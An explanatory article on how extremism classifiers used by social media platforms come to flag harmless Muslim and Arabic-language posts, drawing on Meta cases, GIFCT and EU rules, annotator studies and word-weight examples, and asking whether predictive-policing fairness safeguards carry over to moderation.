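# Racial and religious bias in extremism classifiers, and whether predictive-policing safeguards work for content moderation

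## Extremism classifiers and the fairness safeguards of predictive policing

An extremism classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely a post is to break a rule or law against extremist or terrorist content. Social media platforms use these models because people cannot read everything users upload. Facebook alone removed more than 56 million items of terrorist propaganda in 2022, and it finds roughly 98% of such material before any user reports it, according to Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online*. A classifier learns from examples that people have already sorted. If religious or racial terms are common in the extremist examples and rare in the others, the model can learn to treat the terms themselves as signs of extremism, and it will then flag harmless posts by or about the people they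 describe.

Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crimes will occur or who will commit them. It has a related problem with race, and its critics and developers have proposed safeguards. These safeguards may not work on text, images and video, though anyone auditing an extremism classifier, or judging someone else's audit, will be tempted to borrow them.

Before a wedding in Pakistan in June 2023, an Instagram user posted a photo of themselves dressed as a bride at one of the celebrations, with the caption "alhamdulillah", an everyday expression meaning "praise be to God". Meta, which owns Instagram, removed the post under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and argued that if the phrase was the reason for the removal, the practice was highly damaging for Muslims on Instagram.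 After the Board raised the case, Meta found that the post did not refer to any dangerous organisation or person and restored it. The Oversight Board's *Praise be to God* describes the case, and Meta acknowledges the error in its own *Praise be to God* (2023).

It is unclear from either account whether a classifier or a person picked out the post. This matters to an auditor because a biased model, a careless reviewer and a crude list of banned words can all result in a missing post, but each needs a different repair. Sometimes there is more than one cause. In May 2021 Facebook deleted posts reporting that Israeli forces had stormed the Al-Aqsa Mosque. The hashtag #AlAqsa was on a blocklist, which requires no machine learning. But Macdonald and colleagues recount that a later review by the consultancy BSR also pointed to Arabic classifiers that may err more often on Palestinian Arabic, and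 to posts that may not have reached reviewers who understood the dialect.

### Matching and classification

One of the two main ways platforms search for extremist content is matching, which finds copies of known material. A person first decides that an image or video is terrorist content, and software converts the file into a hash, a string of data meant to identify that file and no other. The software then computes a hash for each new upload and checks it against a database of known hashes. With a cryptographic hash, changing the colour of one pixel produces a completely different value, so a trivial edit defeats the check. In the 24 hours after the Christchurch attacks of 2019, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million videos of the attack at upload but had to remove another 300,000 copies after they appeared, partly because more than 800 visually distinct versions were in circulation. Platforms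 therefore tend to use perceptual hashes, which give similar-looking files similar values.

A hash does not record why someone posted a file, so the same clip matches in a recruitment channel and in a news report. But hash matching is very unlikely to flag a new wedding photo. It does not learn from words, and any bias it has comes from which files people choose for the database.

An extremism classifier categorizes posts that nobody has seen before. To build one, annotators label each post in a large collection with a category, such as extremist or not extremist. The classifier learns from some of these labelled posts, called the training set. The non-extremist posts in that set, called negative examples, matter as much as the extremist ones because the model learns whatever distinguishes the two groups, relevant or not. Developers hold back other labelled posts as a test set to measure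 how well the model does on posts outside its training. If annotators made the same mistakes in both sets, the test will not reveal them, and the reported accuracy will be too high.

The classifier scores each new post, and the platform flags or removes posts that score above a threshold it sets. In 2018 Facebook described a tool of this kind for posts that might signal support for Islamic State or al-Qaeda. The tool automatically removed posts with very high scores and put others with high scores at the front of the queue for human moderators. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) lists the same outcomes for classifiers generally: a post stays up, is removed or goes to a person for review.

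Increasingly, another model does the review instead of a person. Citing the *Financial Times*, Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026, and that the company wanted to automate 90% or more for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. In March, Meta (2026) had promised to keep people in the highest-risk decisions. Its examples were appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, and did not include the removal of a single post.

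Meta says its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some Meta staff told the *Guardian* the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Both claims can be true, because average performance across all languages and rules can improve while errors on Arabic posts get worse.

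### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier checks 100,000 posts, of which 100 really are extremist. The numbers here are invented, to show how the measures work.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist posts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All posts | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The base rate, the share of all posts that are extremist, is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The false negative rate, the share of extremist posts that the classifier misses, is 10 of 100, or 10%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, is 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Although these error rates sound low, 999 of the 1,089 posts it flags are harmless, or about eleven in twelve. The base rate is so low that even a small error rate among harmless posts produces far more false flags than correct ones.

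Low base rates are realistic. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%, though it gives no figure for terrorism.

The table also doesn't show whether some kinds of harmless posts are wrongly flagged more often than others. If 10,000 of the harmless posts contain an Islamic phrase, and 500 of the 999 wrongly flagged posts are among them, the false positive rate is 5% for those posts and about 0.56% for the other harmless posts, a ninefold gap even though the overall rate is only 1%.

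Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. After the attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the threshold for posts from Israel and Gaza in its classifier for graphic and violent content, which is a different model from an extremism classifier. Meta then automatically removed posts even when the model was less confident about them, as the Oversight Board (2024) explained. The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* describes two removed posts that human moderators later restored. One appeared to show a Hamas kidnapping, and the other the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had by then raised thresholds and switched off some error-prone systems while it worked on them, and it counted half as many mistakes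 in the United States.

Company error figures need the same care, because they depend on what the company divides by. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. For late 2025, it reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of removals and the second is a share of everything users posted. Meta counts that content in the hundreds of billions of pieces a quarter, and an error rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every hundred billion pieces.

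Neither figure covers extremism rules separately, or any one language or religion. But Macdonald and colleagues report that, according to an internal figure leaked in 2021, 77% of the Arabic-language content Facebook had removed for promoting terrorism should have stayed up. Like the eleven in twelve above, this is a share of removals, not the false positive rate for Arabic posts. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish error rates by region and language for its rules on praise and support of dangerous organisations, but Meta declined.

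### Forecasting places and people

Place-based predictive policing forecasts where crime is likely, so that police can patrol there. Many of these tools are based on the idea that reported crimes cluster in small areas, or hot spots. Person-based predictive policing estimates the risk that a particular person will commit a crime or become involved in one. Such a forecast can do harm before anyone tests its accuracy. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles cited the shooting of Robert McDaniel in Chicago as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the prediction that he would be involved in a shooting led to one.

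Both kinds of tool learn from police records, which partly reflect where the police patrolled. More patrols in a neighbourhood produce more arrests, the arrests enter the data as crime, and the model then recommends more patrols. Alikhademi, Drobina and colleagues trace this argument to Lum and Isaac in *A review of predictive policing from the perspective of fairness*. Lum and Isaac add that race and ethnicity strongly influence whom officers stop and search. Redmiles noted that arrests are also a poor measure of crime because they include wrongful arrests and omit offences that led to no arrest.

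A place-based model can still reflect race when race is left out of its data. Rashida Richardson of Northeastern University told the same workshop that centuries of segregation have tied race to location in the United States, so most data about space can act as a proxy. A proxy is a feature that reveals a protected characteristic (a trait, such as race or religion, on which the law forbids discrimination) without naming it. Richardson cited a 2021 analysis by Sankin and colleagues of one place-based algorithm, which made the most predictions for the neighbourhoods with the smallest share of White residents. Unequal predictions do not by themselves prove bias, because crime rates may differ between neighbourhoods, but the records needed to check this come from the policing in question.

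The safeguards proposed in response come down to five:

- Blinding removes protected characteristics, and sometimes their proxies, from what a model can use.
- Comparing error rates between groups shows whether a model wrongly flags, or wrongly misses, members of one group more often than members of another.
- Controlling feedback loops means stopping a system's decisions from distorting the data from which it next learns.
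- Human review puts a person between the model's output and any action, with the power to overrule it.
- Outside audit lets people who neither built nor bought the system test it and publish what they find.

None of these safeguards has an established record in policing. Alikhademi and colleagues found little academic research on fairness in police machine learning, and they note that unclear standards and secret source code make evaluation hard. Redmiles counted at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, which no system can satisfy all at once. Human review is subject to what the law professor Elizabeth Joh called the handoff problem. An officer who has seen many predictions for one area may start to favour that area from memory, without a current prediction or fresh observation. An auditor who borrows a safeguard from policing therefore has to ask both whether it worked there and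 whether it suits the moderation of online posts.

### From tables to language

A predictive-policing model usually takes a table as input. Each row is a place or a person, and each column holds one kind of fact, such as last month's burglaries on a block or a person's prior arrests. If one column holds race, an analyst can see it, delete it and check what changes. The remaining columns may still reveal race, which is Richardson's point about segregation, but there are a finite number of them and someone can check each one.

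A moderation model takes language and images as input, and the bridal post has no separate field for the user's religion. The religion shows in an Arabic phrase, and perhaps in the clothes or the account name. The phrase is also what the user wanted to express, so removing it would leave little of the caption. In other posts, the signal may be a dialect, a place name, or a flag in the background of a video. Many of these features also help distinguish real propaganda from other content, since a post that praises an armed group may well use religious language to do it.

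Comparing error rates is also difficult because an auditor has to know who belongs to which group. The standard group measures, as Alikhademi and colleagues set out, divide the population by a protected characteristic. A platform usually does not know an author's race or religion, and even if it did, the error may concern someone other than the author. If a classifier reacts to the word "mosque" and wrongly removes a Christian reporter's post about one, an auditor must decide whether to count the error by the reporter's religion or by the subject of the post.

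The outcome also differs, because whether a burglary took place is a matter of fact, even where arrest records are a poor guide to it, while whether a post is extremist is a judgement about its meaning. Under the European Union's regulation on terrorist content, for example, footage that would count as incitement in one post can be lawful journalism in another. The classification depends on intention and context, which Macdonald and colleagues consider people better suited to judge than algorithms. Meta first judged the bridal post a violation and later judged it harmless, although the post had not changed. A false positive rate for an extremism classifier therefore compares its output with people's judgements of each post, and those people may share the bias that the auditor is looking for.

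## Deciding what counts as extremist and who labels it

Bias can enter an extremism classifier before anyone collects any posts. People first define what counts as extremist and decide which groups the definition covers. Annotators then apply it to posts by people they usually know nothing about. If any of these decisions are harsher on one religion or region than on others, the classifier learns the same bias.

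### The European Union's definition

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) contains a legal definition of terrorist content, which national authorities apply when they order a platform to remove a post. It covers only material that a user makes available to the public, so private messages fall outside it. Such material is terrorist content if it:

- incites a terrorist offence, including indirectly by glorifying terrorist acts, and so causes a danger that someone will commit one;
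- solicits a person or group to commit such an offence or contribute to it;
- solicits people to take part in the activities of a terrorist group;
- gives instruction in weapons, explosives or other methods for the purpose of committing such an offence; or
- threatens to commit such an offence.

An annotator who has matched a post to one of these types still has to check the exclusions. The regulation exempts material shared for education, journalism, art or research, or to prevent or counter terrorism. It also exempts polemic or controversial views in public debate. To decide whether the exemption applies, somebody has to assess the "true purpose" of sharing the material.

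Some of this is visible in the post itself. A call to join a group usually names the group, and bomb-making instructions are easy to recognise. But the purpose of the instructions, the danger that follows from praise, and the reason for sharing a clip depend on the author and the audience. Suppose a dataset holds the same 30 seconds of attack footage from an armed group's channel, a news report and a university lecture. The footage is probably terrorist content in the first case but not in the other two. If the dataset stores only the footage and a label, nothing in it explains why the labels differ. If most of the copies come from the armed group, the classifier may learn that the footage itself is extremist and flag the lecture.

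An official told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) about a video that would clearly have been terrorist content if a university had not shared it for teaching. FRA's *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026) also describes people passing off propaganda as journalism or education, so an annotator can't trust content just because it looks like news.

The regulation takes its offences from criminal law, where courts consider both what defendants did and what they intended. Several of FRA's interviewees thought this made the definition poorly suited to quick decisions outside court. Glorification was the main difficulty, because it depends on whether the author meant to encourage terrorism and is hard to identify even in criminal trials. Some experts wanted to limit the definition to material that should be removed whatever its context, such as images of beheadings. Officials replied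 that the vagueness makes them cautious and that they order removals only in clear-cut cases, but a classifier has to score the unclear posts too.

FRA concluded that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. One expert feared that even academics who study terrorism run a higher risk of removal if they have the wrong name or write in the wrong language. Much of this evidence comes from interviews with practitioners, so an auditor can use it to decide where to look but not to measure how large the gap is.

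Platforms mostly enforce their own rules, which can treat ambiguous posts as violations. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy allows news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation of banned groups, but users must make their intention clear. If they do not, Meta removes the post by default, so an annotator who follows the policy will label an ambiguous post as a violation. For groups in its strictest tier, Meta may also remove references without captions and positive references that do not glorify violence.

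In July 2021 the journalist Rania Khalek posted a photo on Instagram of a billboard outside Baghdad's airport that showed two commanders the United States had killed there. Both were on Facebook's list of dangerous people, and Instagram deleted the photo. Khalek had only wanted to show the surroundings, according to The Intercept's *Revealed*. If decisions like this become training labels, the classifier learns to label ordinary views of Baghdad as extremist.

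The rules also change. Meta used to forbid any "praise, support or representation" of a listed group. The Intercept (2023) reported that Meta loosened the rule that year and admitted internally that the policy had censored more speech than it intended. Labels made before then reflect the stricter rule, so an auditor needs to know when annotators made each label as well as which policy they followed.

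### Lists of designated groups

Lists of designated groups reduce the guesswork in labelling. Even when annotators can't tell what an author intended, they can often see whose logo is on a video. The EU regulation treats a link to a person or group on the EU's own sanctions list as an important but not decisive factor. Some officials told FRA that they could easily apply the idea of glorification only when a post concerned a clearly recognised terrorist organisation, or a specific past attack or attacker. But relying on a list means that the extremist examples come from whichever groups are on it.

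Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and its members share hashes of terrorist material through a common database. At first, the database took only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. Nearly all the hashes therefore concerned al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State or other UN-listed groups, as GIFCT (2021) acknowledged in a review of its rules. Far-right attackers' manifestos did not qualify because no UN-listed group had produced them and the database did not accept PDFs. In an earlier announcement, GIFCT (2021) named only three attacks that had led to exceptions: Christchurch and Halle in 2019, and Glendale, Arizona, in 2020.

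GIFCT widened the rules in July 2021. Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters that it planned to add attackers' manifestos and material from groups including the Proud Boys, the Three Percenters and neo-Nazis, drawing partly on lists from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Under criteria GIFCT (2022) published, material can now qualify if it comes from a UN-listed group, if it comes from the perpetrator of an attack that triggered GIFCT's emergency procedure, or if it is of a certain kind, such as an attacker's manifesto, whoever produced it.

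By the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). About 92% of the hashes had a label for a type of behaviour. Three quarters of those labels were for glorification, the concept that FRA's interviewees found hardest to apply. About 13% of all hashes had a label for a particular attack, and some had both kinds of label. The far-right attacks in Christchurch, Buffalo and Halle account for 56% of the attack-related hashes, or roughly 7% of the database.

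It is hard to tell from these figures whether the old imbalance has gone. The behaviour labels do not record ideology, and a video edited and reposted many times produces many hashes, so the 90,772 hashes for Christchurch do not represent 90,772 different pieces of far-right content. Members also rarely check each other's labels. They had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes, though they mostly agreed with the original decision. Companies can't train a classifier on hashes, because a hash doesn't contain the image. But if a company trains one on the files it has hashed, the training data will have whatever imbalance those files have.

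Meta's own list is longer. The copy that The Intercept published in October 2021 named more than 4,000 people and groups. Terrorism made up over 53% of the entries, militarised social movements 23% and hate 17%, according to Al Bawaba's *Leaked Documents Show Facebook's List of 'Dangerous Individuals and Organizations'* (2021). The company had taken nearly 1,000 of the terrorism entries from a US Treasury sanctions list. Only a few dozen of the more than a thousand terrorist groups listed were based in North America or Western Europe.

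The company sorted the list into three tiers. Users could not praise anyone in Tier 1, even for something peaceful, and 70% of that tier was listed for terrorism. Most of the right-wing American militias were in Tier 3, and users could discuss them freely. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, who reviewed the material, thought the tiers amounted to two separate systems, with the heaviest penalties for Muslim regions and communities.

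Facebook denied this, saying that its definition of terrorism took no account of religion or region and that it had put more than 250 white supremacist groups in its highest tiers. The United Nations, the European Union and five Western governments had together designated only 13.

The tiers are better evidence of unequal treatment than the counts, because they changed what users could say about different groups. The number of Middle Eastern groups on the list may partly reflect where armed groups operate, so the counts alone don't settle the argument. Some entries are also hard to defend as dangerous. For example, Facebook listed the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company as a Tier 1 terrorist organisation because the United States had sanctioned it.

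Names on a list can also overlap with religious language. Several listed organisations have "Al-Aqsa" in their names, and an internal memo suggests that Facebook staff mistook Al-Aqsa Mosque for one of them when they deleted posts about it in May 2021. The Oversight Board later criticised how Meta handled "shaheed", an Arabic word that often means "martyr" but has other meanings. The Board considered the approach overbroad and said it led Meta to remove posts by Arabic speakers and Muslims without serving the policy's purpose.

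Meta's list now has two tiers, but the company still doesn't publish it. *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, which Meta updated in October 2026, describes the company's process as "agnostic to region or ideology". Yet Meta will not remove a group from the list while the US government designates it as a terrorist organisation, and a process that lets one government keep a group on the list can hardly be agnostic about region.

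### Whether official lists should decide the label

There is still a good case for using official lists. The UN, EU and US lists are public and have a legal basis, and two annotators using the same list will usually label a group's official video the same way. Critics can also challenge a specific listing much more easily than an annotator's judgment of a post's tone.

A company that decides for itself which groups are extremist faces other pressures. Internal Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed mentioned anti-Muslim narratives from users and pages of the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, a Hindu nationalist organisation in India. According to The Wire, the documents gave "political sensitivities" as the reason Facebook had not designated the group.

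The objection is that official lists carry the priorities of the states that write them into countries where those states have no authority. The lists can also go out of date. Just Security's *So, What Does Facebook Take Down?* pointed out in 2021 that Colombia's FARC was still on both the US list and Facebook's, five years after it signed a peace agreement. Facebook had defended its lists as a legal obligation, but Just Security argued that US law did not require it to remove users' praise of listed groups. If that is right, Facebook chose to use a sanctions list to restrict what users could say.

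Official lists also cover the far right least, as Facebook's own figure of 13 shows. A developer who took extremist examples only from these lists would have plenty of jihadist propaganda but very little white supremacist material. Lists are most useful for establishing who made a video and much less useful for deciding what an ordinary person meant by mentioning a listed group. An auditor should therefore ask how many extremist labels are based only on a mention.

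### What annotators disagree about

Annotators disagree even when they have the same instructions. Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Beyond Dataset Creation*, using 2,650 posts in English, 2,650 in French and 2,499 in Arabic from sites including Facebook, Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and 4chan. A contractor gathered the posts by keyword and labelled each for radicalisation, on a six-level scale from none to a call for violence against others, and for how strongly it calls for action, on a five-level scale. Far-right posts dominate the English and French data while jihadist posts dominate the Arabic, so a model trained on all three languages could easily treat a post's language as a sign of its ideology.

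The researchers knew little about how the contractor's annotators had worked, so they had two linguists relabel 2,624 of the French posts and 921 of the English ones. They kept the instructions loose to bring out the linguists' own judgement. Both linguists are women and native French speakers. One is a practising Muslim of North African background, aged 25 to 30, and the other is a Catholic of European background, aged 40 to 45. The table shows their agreement as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

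| | French: radicalisation | French: call for action | English: radicalisation | English: call for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two linguists | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Muslim linguist and contractor | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Catholic linguist and contractor | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| All three | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Agreement in English is poor, and on calls for action it is barely better than chance. In French, the contractor's labels for calls for action are much closer to the Catholic linguist's than to the Muslim linguist's. This difference can't be attributed to religion, because the two women also differ in age and ethnicity, the English labels show no such gap, and two people are too few to separate these causes. Nobody labelled the Arabic posts a second time, so the study doesn't measure how much annotators would disagree about Arabic, the language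 of most of the jihadist material.

These disagreements change how good a classifier seems to be. Riabi and colleagues trained a model on the contractor's French labels and scored it with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed posts and false alarms and weights each category equally. The model scored 65.7 out of 100 against the contractor's labels, 52.6 against a majority vote of all three annotators, and 50.3 against labels from a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable annotators. The model and the posts were the same each time, so a score means little without knowing whose labels were treated as correct.

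The researchers also wanted to know whether the model's errors varied with the author's background, but the real posts seldom revealed it. They therefore wrote fictional user profiles, with details such as religion, ethnicity, nationality and job, and had a language model without safety training write posts for each one. The two linguists labelled these posts. On a sample of 300, their agreement (kappa) was between 0.40 and 0.54, depending on the language and the scale.

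The study compared groups using two measures. Demographic parity difference is the largest gap between any two groups in the share of posts that the model classifies as free of any call for action. For religion, it was 0.32 in English and 0.24 in French. Equalised odds difference is the larger of two such gaps, one among posts that contain no call for action and the other among posts that do. It was 0.57 in English and 0.31 in French for religion, 0.68 and 0.35 for ethnicity, and only 0.05 and 0.20 for gender.

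A gap of 0.57 is very large and shows that the model's errors vary with the invented author, but it doesn't show that the model is biased against Muslims. It doesn't identify the religion on which the model did worst, or whether the model wrongly flagged that group's harmless posts or missed its radical ones. A gap between the best and worst groups is also sensitive to very small groups. Buddhists make up 1% of the English profiles, which list "Islam" (21%) and "Muslim" (2%) as separate religions. Some profiles gave the religion as "Islam (Jihadism)", which confuses the faith with the extremism. The linguists noticed that the generated posts sometimes relied on stereotyped keywords, and one profile describes a Jewish nurse in Toronto who supports the Ku Klux Klan. An auditor would need real posts to find out whom these errors harm.

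### Dialect and the choice of annotators

Research on toxic language, which is a different task from detecting extremism, provides clearer evidence of annotator bias. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled toxic in widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets reproduced the pattern, labelling tweets in the dialect, and tweets by self-identified African Americans, as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets.

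The researchers then tested whether more information would change the labels. They showed some annotators only the tweet. They also told others its probable dialect or asked them to think about the author's likely race. Annotators who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

This complicates borrowing blinding from predictive policing. Hiding the speaker's background from annotators may make their labels worse, because they then judge unfamiliar speech by the standards of their own. However, labelling fewer tweets offensive does not necessarily make the labels more accurate. Some annotators may have become reluctant to criticise a Black author, and there is no independent record of which tweets were truly offensive.

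Other researchers have confirmed parts of the result. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and every classifier predicted abuse more often in African American English. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Neither study repeated the experiment of telling annotators about dialect, but the second suggests that the choice of annotators matters as well as their instructions.

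In the AI4Dignity project, led by the anthropologist Sahana Udupa, fact-checkers with local knowledge in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya gathered and labelled a dataset of about 20,000 social media passages. They distinguished derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech, so rudeness and incitement could be labelled differently. The project covered "extreme speech", a wider category than extremist content. Fact-checkers have their own political views, but they are more likely than a distant contractor to recognise a local joke, a slur or a religious phrase. Careful annotation is expensive, however. Riabi and colleagues spent 72,000 euros and twelve person-months on their two linguists' work.

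## How religious and racial terms become signals of extremism

Extremist posts are so rare that a random sample would contain very few. Researchers therefore search where they expect extremism and give annotators the posts they find to label. How they search affects which words the extremist examples have in common.

### Collecting the extremist examples

Fernandez and Alani, in *Artificial Intelligence and Online Extremism*, reviewed research on detecting extremism online, with a focus on jihadism. They list five common ways of collecting data:

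- searching for posts that contain certain terms, such as "ISIS" or "daesh";
- finding users who shared a particular link, image or piece of propaganda;
- gathering the followers of seed accounts, which researchers already know to be extremist;
- gathering people who comment on radical channels, for example on YouTube; and
- using archived data from accounts that a platform has blocked or suspended.

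Each method relies on an assumption, for example that people who follow an extremist agree with them. Often nobody checks the assumption, or students and crowdworkers check only part of the data.

It can be badly wrong to assume that people linked to extremist groups or accounts are extremists themselves. In one study that Fernandez and Alani describe, Bermingham and colleagues collected 135,000 comments from a YouTube group whose purpose was "the conversion of infidels", and found that its members mostly discussed religion. Following jihadist accounts is also an unreliable sign, because journalists and researchers follow them in order to write about them. *A Longitudinal Dataset of Twitter ISIS Users* (Karimi, Squicciarini and colleagues, 2022) covers people who engaged with known Islamic State accounts at least once in 2014 or 2015. Some had supported the group by retweeting it, but others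 had only quoted its tweets, which people also do to argue with them, and the researchers call some of these connections uncertain.

Harmless posts therefore end up among the extremist examples. Fernandez and Alani mention a headline about Islamic State hacking a Swedish radio station, and a tweet arguing that armed jihad is for defending Muslims, not for founding a caliphate. Another tweet advises people to pray if they want to talk to Allah, and to read the Qur'an if they want Allah to talk to them. If that tweet is labelled extremist, a classifier can learn only religious content from it.

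Fernandez and Alani also identify four biases that remain when every label is correct. One is terminology bias, which arises because a list of search terms finds only people who use those terms. *#FailedRevolutions* (2015) sorted Arabic tweets into support for and opposition to Islamic State by the name each tweet used for the group. The full name, which includes the word "state", usually meant support, and an abbreviation usually meant opposition. A classifier trained on the result could label a news agency as a supporter because it uses full names.

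Time-period bias comes from collecting posts over only a few months. The classifier then learns to use the names of politicians and towns in the news at the time as signals, but a town's name may indicate the opposite class once an extremist group loses control of the town. Graph-sampling bias occurs when researchers build a dataset outwards from seed accounts, because the posts they collect depend on which seeds they chose and whether they followed retweets, replies or followers. Geographical bias occurs when the posts come from one region, because people elsewhere write differently.

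Which ideology researchers study also matters. *Down the Rabbit Hole* (Govers, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 51 studies of extremism, radicalisation and hate speech. Of the 13 on extremism, ten covered Islamist movements and five covered the far right, with some covering both. Researchers working on Islamist extremism often used Islamic State's official magazines as a standard for extremist text. For example, the detector in *Understanding the Radical Mind* (2019) compares Twitter users with a "radical profile" built from *Dabiq*, the group's English-language magazine. An analysis of *Dabiq*'s first 11 issues, cited by Fernandez and Alani, found that religion is a frequent subject, so a profile built from the magazine can easily include ordinary religious vocabulary.

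### Who is missing from the negative examples

One of the few public datasets in this field contains about 17,000 pro-ISIS tweets and is hosted on the data-sharing site Kaggle. Risdal explains in *Dataset Spotlight* that it came from a company called Fifth Tribe, where Khuram Zaman wanted to help people develop messages against violent extremism. The tweets come from just over 100 "fanboys", on average up to about 170 each, so a classifier may partly learn to recognise particular people. De Smedt, De Pauw and Van Ostaeyen (2018) tested their own detector on the set in *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* and considered about 10% of it fairly neutral reporting rather than propaganda.

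*Contextual Semantics for Radicalisation Detection on Twitter*, by Fernandez and Alani, examines whether supporters of Islamic State use the same words differently from journalists, researchers and religious people. It compares pro-ISIS tweets with a set of 122,000 tweets from "general" Twitter users, both available on Kaggle. The analysis covers the pro-ISIS tweets and 97,000 tweets by general users that contain terms linked to radicalisation. Classifiers that took account of the context of these terms did better than classifiers that ignored it.

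This is a better comparison than most, because both groups share a vocabulary. But nobody verified who the general users were. Fernandez and Alani acknowledge that such a group may include devout Muslims and reporters, or may be mostly ordinary users who once mentioned the same things. Tweets about a war in Syria can't replace tweets about prayer, even if both mention Islam. An auditor would want to know how many of the negative examples come from practising Muslims writing about their religion, but couldn't find out from this dataset.

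Many studies use random posts as their non-extremist examples. Most random users write about everyday subjects such as work or pets, so the easiest way for a classifier to separate their posts from jihadist propaganda is by mentions of Islam. It never has to distinguish a jihadist's posts from an imam's. Sometimes researchers also collect the two groups of posts in different years. A politician's name can then become a sign that a post is harmless because nobody was discussing that politician when the extremist posts were collected.

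### How a word acquires a weight

Suppose that "Allah" appears in 60% of the extremist examples and 1% of the negative ones. A simple classifier can give the word a log-likelihood weight, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between these two shares:

ln(0.60 ÷ 0.01) = ln(60) ≈ 4.1

A word with a weight of zero is equally common in extremist and harmless posts, and a word with a negative weight is more common in harmless ones. A method called naive Bayes adds the weights of the words in a post to a starting value that reflects the base rate. A weight of 4.1 multiplies the odds that the post is extremist by 60.

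The tweet about prayer shows the effect. Suppose, again using invented ratios, that "pray" is ten times as common in the extremist examples as in the negative ones, and "Qur'an" 40 times as common. Their weights are about 2.3 and 3.7, and with "Allah" the total is 10.1, which multiplies the odds by 60 × 10 × 40, or 24,000. If the developer sets the starting odds to a realistic base rate of 0.1%, or 1 to 999, the final odds are about 24 to 1. The classifier therefore assigns this harmless religious advice a 96% probability of being extremist.

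The score is so high partly because naive Bayes treats each word as separate evidence. People who write "Allah" are much more likely than others to write "Qur'an", so the classifier counts a single fact, that the post is about Islam, three times. Logistic regression reduces this double counting by fitting all the weights together, but religious words will usually still get positive weights if they help to separate the two groups. In a neural network, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so no word has a fixed weight. But training still reinforces any pattern that separates the examples, and if religion separates them, training does little to make the network learn anything subtler.

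This can happen even if annotators are unprejudiced and label every example correctly. The weight depends as much on the negative examples as on the extremist ones. If "Allah" appeared in 30% of the negative examples, its weight would fall to ln(2), or about 0.7.

### Sharia, umma and kill

De Smedt and colleagues published statistics of this kind for real tweets. Their system detects what they call jihadist hate speech, meaning propaganda, incitement and threats from members or fans of groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda, so it is close to an extremism classifier. They collected 49,311 tweets from 367 accounts, mainly after ten attacks between January 2015 and December 2016. Their safe examples were 35,166 tweets from 66 accounts that discussed Islam, Iraq, Syria and similar subjects without hate, plus 15,000 random tweets on topics from cooking to sports.

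For each word, the table shows what share of the tweets containing it came from the hateful group. The last column gives an approximate log-likelihood weight, which is simple to calculate from this share because the two groups are almost the same size.

| Word | Meaning | Hateful share | Uses | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kafir, kuffar, kufr | unbeliever(s) | 98% | 1,349 | 3.9 |
| umma | the worldwide Muslim community | 90% | 737 | 2.2 |
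| sharia | religious law | 88% | 305 | 2.0 |
| jihad | struggle, or war against unbelievers | 79% | 978 | 1.3 |
| dogs, pigs | insults for various groups | 75% | 229 | 1.1 |
| kill | | 67% | 2,560 | 0.7 |

By this measure, "umma" and "sharia" are much stronger signs of jihadist hate speech than "kill". Arabic words with a share above 95% include "mercy", the word for the oneness of God, and the opening of the phrase "in the name of Allah the Merciful". The raised index finger emoji, which can also refer to the oneness of God, has a share of 96%.

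Some of these figures partly reflect how the researchers searched. They found hateful accounts by looking for words such as "kuffar" and then read the tweets to confirm, which helps explain why "kuffar" was common in the tweets they collected.

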